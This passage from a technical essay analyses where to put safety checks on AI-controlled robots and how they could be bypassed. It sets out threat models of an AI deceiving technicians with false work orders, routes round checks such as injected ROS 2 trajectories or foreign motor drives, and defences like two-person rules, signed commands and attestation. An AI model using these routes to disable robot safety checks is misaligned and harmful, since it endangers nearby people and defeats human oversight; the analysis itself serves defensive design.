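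Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed incorrect claims online, discarded the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Claude's team worked faster, but members of both teams guessed that the other team would do better in a quiz on the robot's software. Claude's team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds with less than five metres of room, which sent it towards the other team's table.

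In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The model still could not get the ball back. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

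Two teams on a single day are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the follow-up leaves little doubt about its direction. The results are worrying for a check in the planning software. Connecting an unchecked computer to the controller was the bypass with the lowest cost in the elbow example, at 1, and a helper who only has to plug in a cable may lower that cost further. The evidence about a check in the motor driver is much weaker, because nobody in either experiment rewired a motor, replaced a drive or defeated a protection.

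*WIP* (2026), a small exploratory study, followed a student who debugged electronics with a language model. The model supplied accurate information about the hardware and raised the student's confidence, but the student had to keep correcting its misunderstandings of the physical circuit. A helper who doesn't understand the circuit could hardly make those corrections. The AI therefore needs a more skilled helper for more difficult alterations, and a skilled helper is more likely to notice that the alteration would remove a safety check. Deception should work better for plugging in a cable than for bypassing a driver, unless a false work order gives a plausible reason for the alteration.

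### People who did not know whom they worked for

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, both run by humans who used ChatGPT for part of the work. The Russian operators set up a supposed research centre and recruited people in Latin America to conduct studies for it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's conclusion that these employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research, done in good faith.

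In Peru, the same operators did something closer to sending a false work order. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The operators took credit for some events they had not caused, but a Peruvian news outlet reported that one such school activity did take place. The schools seem to have acted because the request appeared to come from the authority, and a technician might do the same with a message that appeared to come from the robot's manufacturer.

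These cases are good evidence that people will do real work for a purpose hidden from them. But the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, so the cases are weak evidence that an AI can organise the deception.

No one has documented a case of an AI getting a person to disable a safety check on a robot, whether or not the person realized it. None of the six kinds of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman involved altering a machine. Researchers have measured hiring, persuasion and technical help separately, but an AI would have to combine them on one machine without anyone raising the alarm.

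### Whether hardware removes the human target

Tegmark and Omohundro use human weakness as an argument for provable contracts. Military personnel carry out the rules for launching a nuclear weapon, and an advanced AI could probably manipulate them through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. Giving a small group the power to cause a catastrophe makes its members targets. Since the AI should not have that power either, Tegmark and Omohundro would put the conditions for each dangerous action into secure hardware.

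For the elbow, this means no supervisor could approve a command without a certificate, so an AI would gain nothing by persuading one. This helps because a supervisor with an override could let a dangerous motion through in seconds, at any hour and from another city.

People have to install and inspect the circuit that holds the check, replace it when it fails and decide whether the replacement is genuine. An AI that can persuade a supervisor can instead try to persuade a technician to alter the circuit. Putting the check in hardware does make the AI's task harder, because the technician has to be at the robot, needs time and parts, and may leave traces. But it also concentrates the risk, because one technician may service hundreds of robots.

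Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. Besides tamper detection, they propose provable meta-contracts, which are secure hardware that controls who may create or change other contracts, for instance by a vote. A meta-contract could require several approvals before anyone updates the elbow's check. It would govern changes made through the official route, but it would not stop a technician from bypassing the check by connecting a foreign drive.

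### Rules for the people who maintain the check

A two-person rule requires a second qualified person to be present whenever anyone opens the part of the robot that holds the check. Let q be the probability that the AI wins over or deceives any one person, and ρ the correlation between its success with one and with the other. The probability that it succeeds with both is

P = q² + ρ q(1 − q)

If q is 10% and the two people judge independently, P is 1%. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, P is 5.5%. If both rely on the same false work order, the correlation is close to 1 and P rises to nearly 10%. The rule therefore works better against a lone accomplice than against a deception that fools both people.

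Verifying the order through a separate channel deals with that weakness. The technician calls the manufacturer to ask whether the order exists, using a number obtained when the robot was installed rather than one from the order. The call must not depend on any system that the AI can alter. If the AI can write to the maintenance software, it can forge both the order and a confirmation there. In Peru, a call to the real education authority would probably have exposed the impersonation.

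When repair is split from re-enabling, the person who repairs the robot cannot put it back into service. A second person examines the work, sends the robot a harmless test command without a valid certificate, and confirms that the arm stays still. This test would catch a driver whose check no longer works. It could miss an added connection that lets commands in from elsewhere, so the second person also has to inspect the wiring, and seals may help with that.

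| Helper | Two-person rule | Order verified separately | Repair split from re-enabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing accomplice | Helps unless both people take part | Helps only if others refuse access without a verified order | Helps if the second person is independent |
| Paid worker with a harmless-looking task | Helps if the second person knows the robot | Helps if the site demands an order | Helps if the inspection finds the change |
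| Technician with a false work order | Little help if both trust the order | Helps most | Helps if the inspection finds the change |
| Owner who wants the limit gone | No help if the owner picks both people | No help if the owner issues the order | Helps only if an outsider re-enables the robot |

These rules slow repairs, and people will evade them if the delays are too long. If a workshop has one technician on the night shift, a robot that fails at midnight stands idle until morning. Sooner or later somebody will share the second person's password. The manufacturer could re-enable the robot remotely, but its employee would see only the photographs and readings that the technician or the robot sends, and an AI with access to the robot's software might falsify the readings.

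The owner is the hardest case because the owner appoints the staff and writes the orders. An outside approver, such as the manufacturer or an insurer, could refuse to re-enable the original driver after an unexplained repair. With an ordinary motor, though, the owner could leave that driver off and run the motor with another drive, which needs no approval.

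## A check in the planning software or the controller firmware

A proof check in the planning software or the controller firmware is a program, so a designer can add it to an existing robot without changing any electronics. But anyone who can change the software on the computer that runs the check can also remove it.

### Planning software

For the elbow, a check in the planning software can use the whole planned movement, a map of the bench and the estimated position of the person standing at it. It has up to 100 milliseconds for each command. A certificate can therefore cover the whole movement and show, for example, that the forearm stays at least 30 centimetres from the person until it comes to rest.

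Autoware, an open-source driving system, similarly separates the planner from the controller. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes how the planning module publishes a trajectory of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller picks a waypoint to aim for and computes a steering angle and an acceleration, by default every 0.03 seconds. The waypoints carry no information about pedestrians or parked cars, so any proof that the trajectory avoids them has to be complete before the controller takes over.

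The vehicle will not follow the trajectory exactly. Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified model of the controller brings the vehicle close to its waypoint at roughly the right speed. He then compared recordings of simulated drives with the model's assumptions. The real Autoware controller reached its target positions to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and its target speeds to within about 0.8 metres per second. If a certificate left only 0.3 metres between a car and a parked van, the car could scrape the van even if the proof was valid. A check in the planning software has to add a margin for such errors, and it has to assume the size of that margin without verifying it, because the errors depend on downstream firmware. The margin might have to be larger on a real road than in a simulator.

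A more serious weakness is that the controller also accepts commands from other senders. Autoware's programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a common robotics framework in which any program can publish to a topic and every subscriber to that topic receives the message. ROS 2 has security extensions that restrict who may publish, but they are off by default. Unless these are turned on, a second program on the same network can send its own trajectory, and the controller has no way to check whether a proof check has accepted it. A laptop on the elbow's service port or a spare planner installed for testing can bypass the check in the same way. People can use any of these routes without tampering with the check or knowing that it exists.

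A designer can prevent most bypasses of a check in the planning software by having the check sign every trajectory it accepts and having the controller refuse the rest. The signature should also cover a counter, so that nobody can replay an old trajectory that was safe when it was signed. The controller would verify only ten signatures a second, and the check would still have its rich data and 100 milliseconds to examine each trajectory. The planner must have no access to the signing key, so the check needs its own processor or a protected area of memory. But the controller firmware would then enforce the check, so anyone who can rewrite the firmware can remove the signature test.

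### Controller firmware

A firmware check can test either the input or the output of the control program. At the input, it tests the planner's targets but relies on the control program to carry them out correctly. At the output, it tests each torque command just before it reaches the motor driver, so it also catches errors in the control program. The output is the better place if the controller is a neural network, as in Figure's humanoid, because a proof about a target guarantees little about the torques such a network will produce.

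A check at the output receives joint angles, speeds and torques and has one millisecond to run, which leaves little time to read a long proof. Engineers can instead prove once, in advance, that every command that satisfies a short formula is safe. The firmware then only has to evaluate the formula, and the certificate only has to contain the numbers that go into it. Torque commands that enter at the motor driver still bypass the check.

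The design must also specify what happens when a command fails the check. A runtime enforcer is a program or circuit that sits between a system and its surroundings and changes the system's actions so that they satisfy a rule.

### How an enforcer corrects a compromised controller

Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, designed enforcers for the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. In each scan cycle, such a controller reads its sensors, computes its commands and sends them out. Modern controllers accept only legitimate firmware, but anyone with network or USB access can typically alter the control program that runs on it. The paper therefore puts the enforcer on a separate device between the controller and the plant, with no internet or USB connection.

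In each cycle, the enforcer receives the sensor readings first and forwards them to the controller. Until the controller finishes its cycle, the enforcer checks each of its actions, passing those the rule allows at that point and suppressing the rest. If the rule still requires an action when the controller finishes, the enforcer inserts its own safe sequence. The two devices are synchronized again when the next cycle starts.

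The insertion step solves a problem that the same team described a year earlier. In *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020) derived an enforcer from the controller's uncorrupted program. When the enforcer could only correct or suppress commands, malware could leave the controller stuck partway through a cycle, because suppressing a wrong command does not supply the right one. Letting the enforcer complete the cycle on its own removed the deadlock.

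If a robot's enforcer only deletes a bad torque command, the elbow's driver may keep producing the previous torque. Commanding zero torque instead could drop the forearm and whatever the gripper is holding. The enforcer needs to send a command that brings the arm to a controlled stop, with safe torque off (a standard drive function that stops the power stage from producing torque) as a last resort.

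The 2021 paper tested the enforcers on a simplified water-treatment plant with three tanks. The tanks were simulated, but the controllers ran on three small computers and the enforcers on three FPGAs, chips whose logic circuits an engineer can configure. The team infected the controllers with five pieces of malware in turn.

The first attack stopped one controller from closing a valve, so that the second tank would overflow. The tank overflowed even though the enforcers followed their rules, because the rule for that controller required the pumps to be switched off when the first tank was full but did not mention the valve. The team added a requirement that every request to close the valve must lead to its closure in the same cycle, and the enforcer then closed the valve itself. Proof that an enforcer upholds its rule does not protect against hazards the rule omits. For example, an enforcer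 that only limits the elbow's torque would let the arm press steadily against someone's hand.

In the second attack, malware in another controller subtracted 30 from the measured water level, so the controller never sent a request to close the valve. The enforcer sent the request instead, because it had received the true reading before the malware changed it. Two more attacks were meant to wear out the valve by opening and closing it rapidly, and the last ran a pump on an empty tank. The enforcers prevented all three kinds of damage once they had suitable rules.

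Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcer leaves a controller's actions unchanged as long as they satisfy the rule, and that the combined output satisfies the rule whatever the malware does. They also prove that the enforcer does not introduce deadlocks, provided the rule allows for the time the controller waits at the start of each cycle. The first result matters most to a robot's owner, since mistaken refusals give owners a reason to buy a bypass. But that result assumes accurate sensors. They warn that noisy measurements could make an uncompromised controller look compromised and lead the enforcer to "correct" it. They name robot arms as a future test.

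The enforcers ran at 1 MHz, fast enough for the controllers, which ran at 0.1 to 1 kHz. The elbow's 1 kHz controller would be at the upper end of the tested range. The enforcer is secure only if the attacker cannot tamper with the sensors or their signals on the way to the enforcer, reconfigure the enforcer, or gain physical access to the FPGA. These conditions are harder to meet in a workshop, where an owner can do all three.

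### From a verified model to running code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the physics, whereas the water-treatment rules count scan cycles and somebody has to work out separately how many cycles it takes to fill a tank. An engineer writes a model that combines the permitted control decisions with differential equations for the machine's motion, and proves in KeYmaera X that the model stays safe. VeriPhy then derives a formula that tests whether a real control decision fits the model. It compiles the formula and a safe fallback into machine code, with proofs that each translation, including the rounding of numbers, preserves safety. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists an ARM processor among the targets, and many embedded controllers use ARM designs.

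The paper's example is a robot driving down a corridor. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the robot's top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. A new speed v passes if

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0

The robot may keep driving only if it could not reach the obstacle before the next decision, even at top speed. If the untrusted controller proposes an action that breaks this rule, the fallback stops the robot. A second test compares successive sensor readings with the model and raises an error if the robot moves in a way the proof ruled out.

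The formula also shows how much clearance a faster check saves. If the elbow's forearm can approach a person at 1 metre per second, a check that runs every 100 milliseconds requires 10 centimetres of clearance, and one that runs every millisecond requires 1 millimetre. The corridor model assumes that the robot stops instantly, which Bohrer and colleagues justify by its low speed relative to its braking power. If the forearm instead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 10 centimetres while stopping, which raises the clearances to 20 centimetres and 10.1 centimetres. Moving the check from the planning software to the firmware would nearly halve the clearance in this example, but a check faster than 1 kHz could save at most another millimetre.

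The firmware needs the distance d to use the formula, but it has no camera to measure it. The planner could send d, but a compromised planner could send a false value. The safest source is a sensor that signs its own readings, as in the full design for Jackson and colleagues' model car.

Bohrer and colleagues list the components that their guarantee assumes are correct, including the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code in total), a hand-written parser and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the memory of the code that checks it. This last assumption is the critical one in ordinary firmware, where both programs share a processor and a bug in one can overwrite the other.

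Newer checks handle more complicated rules but take longer to run. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, built an enforcer that predicts continuous motion between a controller's decisions. In their simulation, a faulty cruise controller makes one decision a second and would drive a car to within 10 metres of the car in front. The enforcer delayed one request to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap was large enough, and suppressed a later one. It also inserted two commands between the controller's decisions, first to hold the speed and then to slow down.

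Each event took 4.67 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor. This fits within the planner's 100 milliseconds but not the firmware's single millisecond, and a hard deadline must be met even in the slowest case. The method also works only for kinds of motion where a computer can calculate in advance which states the machine may reach. The paper leaves more complex non-linear systems and tests on physical machines to future work, so the method probably cannot yet handle an arm with several joints.

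### Software checks in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows the danger of letting a check share a computer with the program it checks. Earlier models had independent circuits that prevented the beam from coming on if the machine was set up wrongly. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published an investigation in 1993, found one of the same programming errors in the previous model, where hardware interlocks had kept the error from harming anyone.

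Another error sometimes disabled the check. The program used a one-byte variable to record that it still had to verify the position of a turntable in the beam's path. It added one to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. On every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero, the value that meant no check was due. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. In a firmware loop that runs 1,000 times a second, the same mistake would skip the check about four times a second.

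Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor is that it always be invoked. The Therac-25's check failed this requirement without any attack, because of a counter error that testing could easily miss. A formal proof of the code might have exposed the error, and VeriPhy is an attempt to make such proofs routine. But a proof of the check does not rule out another program overwriting the check's memory. A designer who keeps the check in the firmware should at least give it protected memory, and preferably its own processor and sensor connection.

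### Keeping the checker's code in place

Secure boot prevents a controller from starting with altered firmware. The chip contains a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite, and the robot's manufacturer permanently stores a fingerprint of its public key beside it. When the power comes on, the start-up program checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. If an owner deletes the proof check and loads the altered firmware, the controller will not start. However, anyone who steals the signing key, or talks an employee into misusing it, can remove the check from every robot of that model. The controller should also reject old versions of the firmware, because their signatures remain valid even if they have known flaws.

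Secure boot checks the firmware only when it starts, so an attacker who finds a bug in the running firmware can still change its memory later. If the manufacturer signs the firmware but lets users load their own control programs, as in the industrial controllers above, the proof check must not be in those programs.

Attestation lets a verifier outside the robot check which software the robot contains. The verifier sends the controller a random number. Protected code on the controller uses a secret key to compute a short cryptographic digest of the number and the contents of memory, then sends the digest back. The verifier compares it with the digest that the correct firmware would produce. The random number prevents the controller from reusing an old answer.

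The attestation report shows that the code is present, but not that it ran. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, point out that malware could run an altered program and restore the original before the report, or leave the original untouched and never run it. Their architecture, later known as APEX, adds a hardware monitor beside the processor. The monitor sets a flag when the chosen code starts at its first instruction. It clears the flag if anything interrupts the code, modifies it or changes its output before the controller has finished the report. The signed report includes the flag, which no software can write. On a very simple microcontroller that already has the attestation hardware, the monitor adds about 2% to the registers and 12% to the logic.

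APEX counts an execution as valid only if nothing interrupts it, which rarely suits a robot controller with several urgent tasks. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) removes this restriction on a standard ARM microcontroller running FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system. A protected part of the chip records every interruption and how long it lasted, along with any attempt to touch the task's code or data. The verifier receives this log with the report and decides whether to accept the execution.

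With the system timer at 1 kHz, eight test programs ran 10.6% to 19.8% slower. Starting and finishing each proof takes another 0.11 to 0.21 milliseconds, going by the paper's cycle counts. If the elbow's controller had to produce a proof for every torque command, starting and finishing the proofs alone would take up 11% to 21% of each millisecond. Producing one proof for every 100 commands would take much less time, but a problem might then go unreported for a tenth of a second.

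The system records interference but does not block it, because blocking could disrupt another critical task. The verifier may therefore detect tampering with the check only after the arm has moved. This could be enough for a manufacturer that wants to know which robots are still running the check. To prevent the motion, a later stage would have to reject commands without a valid report.

Neither design covers physical attacks. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the read-only memory, induce faults in the hardware or extract the secret key by measuring the chip from close by. Joia Neto and colleagues also leave out attacks that modify the hardware, and refer to separate tamper-resistance measures. Even if these assumptions hold, the report describes only the controller. The elbow's controller could correctly prove that it had checked every command while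 a second controller, wired to the motor driver, moved the arm.

### Triton and the route for updates

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with the Triton malware. These controllers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut the plant down if a pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. The plant therefore already had the kind of independent layer that Lanotte and colleagues recommend. But its engineers reprogrammed the safety controllers from a workstation that the intruders could reach over the network.

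The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but somebody had left the switch in the position that allowed it. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. If the malware had worked as intended, the intruders might have been able to disable the protection without anyone noticing.

Lanotte and colleagues would rule out this route by forbidding any reconfiguration of the enforcer while it is in service. They argue that its rules follow from the physics of the plant, so upgrades to the control program should not affect it. This is reasonable for a water tank, whose size never changes, but a robot may get a heavier gripper or move to a different bench, and the check's assumptions then need updating. Forbidding reconfiguration also prevents bug fixes while the enforcer is in service.

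A key switch is a sensible compromise for a robot if it physically disconnects the update circuit rather than sending a request to the firmware. A remote attacker cannot turn the key, but an AI could ask a technician to leave it in the programming position "until the next update", which would look much less suspicious than asking them to remove a safety check. If the controller kept the arm from moving while the key was in that position, the mistake would be obvious.

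### openpilot's safety firmware

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, has a similar separation between planner and check, and owners can modify both. A neural network on a computer behind the windscreen plans the steering and speed. Its commands reach the car through a microcontroller with separate safety firmware, which is far smaller than the planner. This firmware checks commands against fixed rules, without any certificate, and blocks those that break them.

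comma.ai bases the rules on two requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake or a cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react. The firmware therefore lets control commands through only after the driver has switched the system on, and limits how strongly and how suddenly it can steer. Where openpilot also controls the speed, typical limits are 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking.

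None of these rules covers pedestrians or lanes, because the firmware receives no camera images. A command to steer gently into a barrier can therefore satisfy every limit. comma.ai relies on an attentive driver to handle such cases, but a person working beside a robot arm may not be watching it and usually has no brake pedal to stop it.

The official firmware leaves out a mode that passes every message, but an owner can compile and install a version that includes it. In 2025, comma.ai's rules for modified versions prohibited weakening driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. Developers who changed the safety firmware had to keep its full set of tests passing and could not use the openpilot name. Breaking the rules meant a ban from comma.ai's servers for the developer and everyone who used that version. The threat of a ban gives developers with many users a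 reason to comply, but it hardly deters a lone owner who does not need the servers.

Secure boot with a key that only comma.ai holds would make such changes much harder, but it would also stop owners from fixing errors or adding support for their own cars, which is much of the appeal of an open-source system. It would protect only comma.ai's own device, since an owner could unplug that device and connect another interface to the same wires.

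## A check in the motor driver or the power electronics

A check in the motor driver applies to every torque command, whether it comes from the original controller firmware, an altered version of it or another device on the same wires. But the driver has only microseconds to run the check and has no data about the room.

### From a torque command to three currents

Lombardi and Poli (2026), in *Modular approach to high power density servo motor drivers with STSPIN32G4*, describe a hand-sized driver for 48 V motors, built from two stacked circuit boards. The control board has a 170 MHz microcontroller and a gate driver, which supplies the voltages that turn the transistors on the power board on and off. Those transistors form three half-bridges, each of which connects one motor wire to either the supply or ground.

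Suppose that the elbow's driver uses the same chip. In each 50-microsecond switching cycle, it measures the currents in the wires and takes the latest reading of the rotor's angle. From these it calculates the torque-producing current i_q, and it corrects any shortfall by changing how long each half-bridge connects its wire to the supply. If the rotor is at electrical angle θ and all the current goes into torque, the three wires carry

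i_a = −i_q sin θ, i_b = −i_q sin(θ − 120°), i_c = −i_q sin(θ + 120°)

When the elbow's current is 10 amperes and θ = 0, about 8.7 amperes flow in through the second wire and out through the third. A quarter of an electrical turn later, 5 amperes flow in through each of those wires and 10 flow out through the first. The driver has to keep shifting the currents this way or the motor stops turning.

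A check in the driver can compare the torque command with a limit before the current control loop runs, or compare the measured currents with a limit afterwards. Checking the measured currents is stricter because it also catches errors in the loop. A check in the power stage receives only on/off switching signals, so it needs its own current sensors to enforce even a torque limit. Without them, it can only let the switching signals through or block them all.

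### Safe torque off

Many industrial drives already have a function that blocks the switching signals. IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for motor drives, calls it safe torque off. Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) gives the example of an operator who opens a guard door while the machine is running. The door switch triggers the function, and the motor coasts to a stop.

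The transistors can switch only while their gate drivers have power. Texas Instruments' design can remove that power through two independent channels, one on the logic side of the gate drivers and one on the transistor side. The motor can run only while both channels' inputs receive 24 V. In a test, the gate drivers signalled the loss of power 2.8 milliseconds after the first input went low, and 7.6 milliseconds after the second did.

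The main supply can stay connected while the motor's torque is off. SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept* describes a two-channel circuit that blocks switching pulses to the output transistors, replacing the older method of disconnecting the drive from the mains. Without those pulses, the transistors cannot produce the shifting pattern of currents that keeps the motor turning. ABB warns in a drive manual that the main circuits remain live and that nobody should work on them until the drive is isolated. If several transistors failed at once, a permanent-magnet motor could still turn by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With ten pole pairs and the elbow's 10:1 gearing, the joint would move by at most 1.8 degrees.

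The standard sets targets for how often such a function may fail dangerously, graded by safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

ABB gives a dangerous failure rate of 3.65 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for its drive, or one failure in about 270 million hours. The drive compares its two channels and stops if they disagree for more than 200 milliseconds.

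All these figures are for random faults. If 10,000 arms each ran for 2,000 hours a year, about two would suffer a dangerous failure each year at the upper limit for SIL 3, and about one would every 14 years at ABB's rate. If owners bypassed the function on one arm in ten, which the evidence on guards and diesel trucks makes plausible, 1,000 arms would be without it. Two channels protect against random faults because they are unlikely to fail at the same time, but someone who opens the cabinet to override one can override the other on the same visit. ABB states that the function is "ineffective against deliberate sabotage or misuse".

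Safe torque off gives a proof check a reliable way to refuse a command, but it does not check the command itself. A steady 24 V signal carries no information about who applied it or why. If the proof check controls this input from outside the driver, someone can bypass the check by applying 24 V to the wire between them. It is safer to put the connection inside the driver.

In humanoid robots, a stop signal may not go directly to the motor drivers. In the feasibility study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a light curtain and a fail-safe controller sent stop signals by radio to a G1 humanoid. The receiver ran on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating, and triggered a balanced halt through the walking software. The stop therefore depended on two layers of uncertified software above the motor drivers.

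### What fits into 50 microseconds

At 170 MHz, a switching cycle of 50 microseconds contains 8,500 clock cycles, and motor control uses many of them. According to a reply to msch (2023) in the chip maker's forum thread *stspin32f0b maximum electrical drive frequency*, this chip family can run at up to about 30 kHz when it estimates the rotor's angle without a sensor. If the processor sets that limit, motor control takes up to 33 microseconds, which leaves about 17 microseconds, or 2,800 clock cycles, for the check.

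The budget varies with the hardware. Texas Instruments measured under one microsecond for the main motor-control calculations on a faster processor core. Berkeley Humanoid Lite's *Motor Controller Firmware Execution Timing Information* reports that reading the angle sensor alone takes 78 microseconds on a 160 MHz controller. The processor can do other work while it waits, but a check on that controller would use an angle more than one switching cycle old.

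The quickest way to confirm where a command came from is a message authentication code. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. In *Chaskey*, Mouha, Mennink and colleagues designed such a code for small processors. On the same type of core as the elbow's chip, it takes about 170 clock cycles for a 16-byte message, or about one microsecond at 170 MHz. Codes based on the standard AES cipher take longer. STMicroelectronics' *STM32G4 Series* gives 41 microseconds for encrypting 32 bytes in software, so an AES-based code would take up most of a switching cycle. Some versions of the chip have a hardware accelerator, and Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on STM32G4 MCU* reports that encryption with authentication runs more than 20 times faster with it.

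Public-key signatures are safer to distribute because the driver needs only a public key, which can't be used to forge commands. They are also thousands of times slower. STMicroelectronics measured 38 to 45 milliseconds to check a signature using P-256, a common type. The hand-optimised library *p256-cm4 0.4.0* takes about 1.2 million clock cycles on a similar chip, or 7.2 milliseconds at 170 MHz. Even a dedicated security module takes 3.1 milliseconds, according to Microchip's *12.2 Performance*.

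Nobody seems to have published a timing for a logical proof checker on a motor-driver chip. The nearest measurements are for cryptographic proofs, which show that a computation was carried out correctly. zkmcu's *Benchmarks*, from a hobby project, reports 75 milliseconds to check a STARK proof and 963 milliseconds to check a Groth16 proof on a 150 MHz chip. The Groth16 proof is only 256 bytes, but the STARK proof is 30.9 kilobytes and would take about a quarter of a second to arrive over a CAN bus, a common connection between controllers and drivers, even at a full megabit per second.

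| Operation | Time | Switching cycles of 50 µs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaskey tag, 16 bytes | 1 µs | 0.02 | Mouha and colleagues |
| AES encryption in software, 32 bytes | 41 µs | 0.8 | STMicroelectronics |
| P-256 signature check, hand-optimised | 7.2 ms | 144 | *p256-cm4 0.4.0* |
| P-256 signature check, maker's library | 38–45 ms | 770–910 | STMicroelectronics |
| STARK proof check | 75 ms | 1,500 | zkmcu |
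| Groth16 proof check | 963 ms | 19,260 | zkmcu |

The driver could still check signatures, because the chip can spread the work over many switching cycles. With 2,800 clock cycles to spare in each switching cycle, the optimised signature check would finish in about 22 milliseconds, soon enough for a planner that issues a command every 100 milliseconds. The chip maker's library would need at least 117 milliseconds and would fall behind.

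A logical proof might be quicker to check than a cryptographic one, but the driver needs a guaranteed maximum time as well as a good average. *Keel* (2026) is a verified proof checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel. Its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so a driver with such a checker could meet its deadline by rejecting any proof above a certain length. *Keel* also rejects forged certificates that an earlier, unverified checker accepted. However, it runs on full-sized computers, and its speed on a small chip is unknown.

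As with a firmware check, engineers can do the proof in advance. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tested this on a motor drive in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. They computed a set of states from which the drive can always stay within its limits. A small optimisation then adjusts any command that would take the drive out of that set. The optimisation took at most 28 microseconds of a 150-microsecond window. That is too long to fit in the 17 microseconds left in each of the elbow's switching cycles, but it could easily run once for each torque command, every millisecond.

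### What the driver can measure

A faster chip would not give the driver more information. Lombardi and Poli's board measures the winding currents, the rotor's position, the supply voltage and the temperature of the transistors, none of which shows that a person is near.

The driver also has no data about the other joints. Suppose the arm is stretched out, with the hand 0.6 metres from the shoulder and 0.3 metres from the elbow. If the elbow turns at 1 radian per second and the shoulder at 2, the hand moves at 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 metres per second. Each driver could be within its own limits while the hand exceeded a limit of 1 metre per second.

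A motor driver may have to rely on an assumption even for the position of its own joint. In the AGILOped humanoid, the angle sensors sit on the motor shafts, before the gears. *AGILOped* explains that the robot folds its legs into a known pose at the start so that the software can infer the joint angles. If the robot starts in the wrong pose, every limit on joint angle shifts by the same error.

Forces can reveal a collision only after it has begun. The framework in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares each joint's position, speed and torque with limits 1,000 times a second. It also estimates the contact force at the hand by combining torques from all the joints, which a single motor driver could not do.

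Simple limits in the driver are still worth having. In the service robot described in *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026), the main computer limits body rotation to 25 pulses per command, but the motor controller accepts any 16-bit number. A device that sends commands directly to the motor controller could request a turn more than a thousand times as large. A one-line limit in the motor controller would prevent this.

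### A full proof upstream and an expiring envelope in the driver

The driver cannot enforce a rule about people by itself, so a designer can split the check. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) similarly argues that, in robots controlled by large AI models, monitors that interpret the scene are too slow to be the last line of defence, and that a much faster layer should apply hard limits to the commands that reach the motors.

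In the split design, an upstream checker with its own processor verifies the full proof for the whole arm, using data about the person. It then sends each driver an envelope, a short message with the largest torque and speed allowed and the time for which the permission lasts. The driver enforces the envelope without seeing the proof. For the elbow, it keeps the power stage switching only while

|N · η · k_t · i_q| ≤ τ_max, |ω| ≤ ω_max and t − t_0 ≤ T

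where ω is the joint's speed, T the lifetime of the envelope and t_0 the moment from which the driver counts it. With τ_max at 9 newton-metres, the first condition limits i_q to 10 amperes. The driver reduces larger torque commands to the limit, and cuts torque if the joint turns too fast or the envelope lapses. These comparisons take a tiny part of a switching cycle.

Limiting only torque and time would not be enough. If the elbow has an inertia of 0.3 kg·m², a net torque of 9 newton-metres adds 0.6 radians per second to its speed in 20 milliseconds. That is harmless once, but if permission were renewed for a full second, the joint would gain 30 radians per second.

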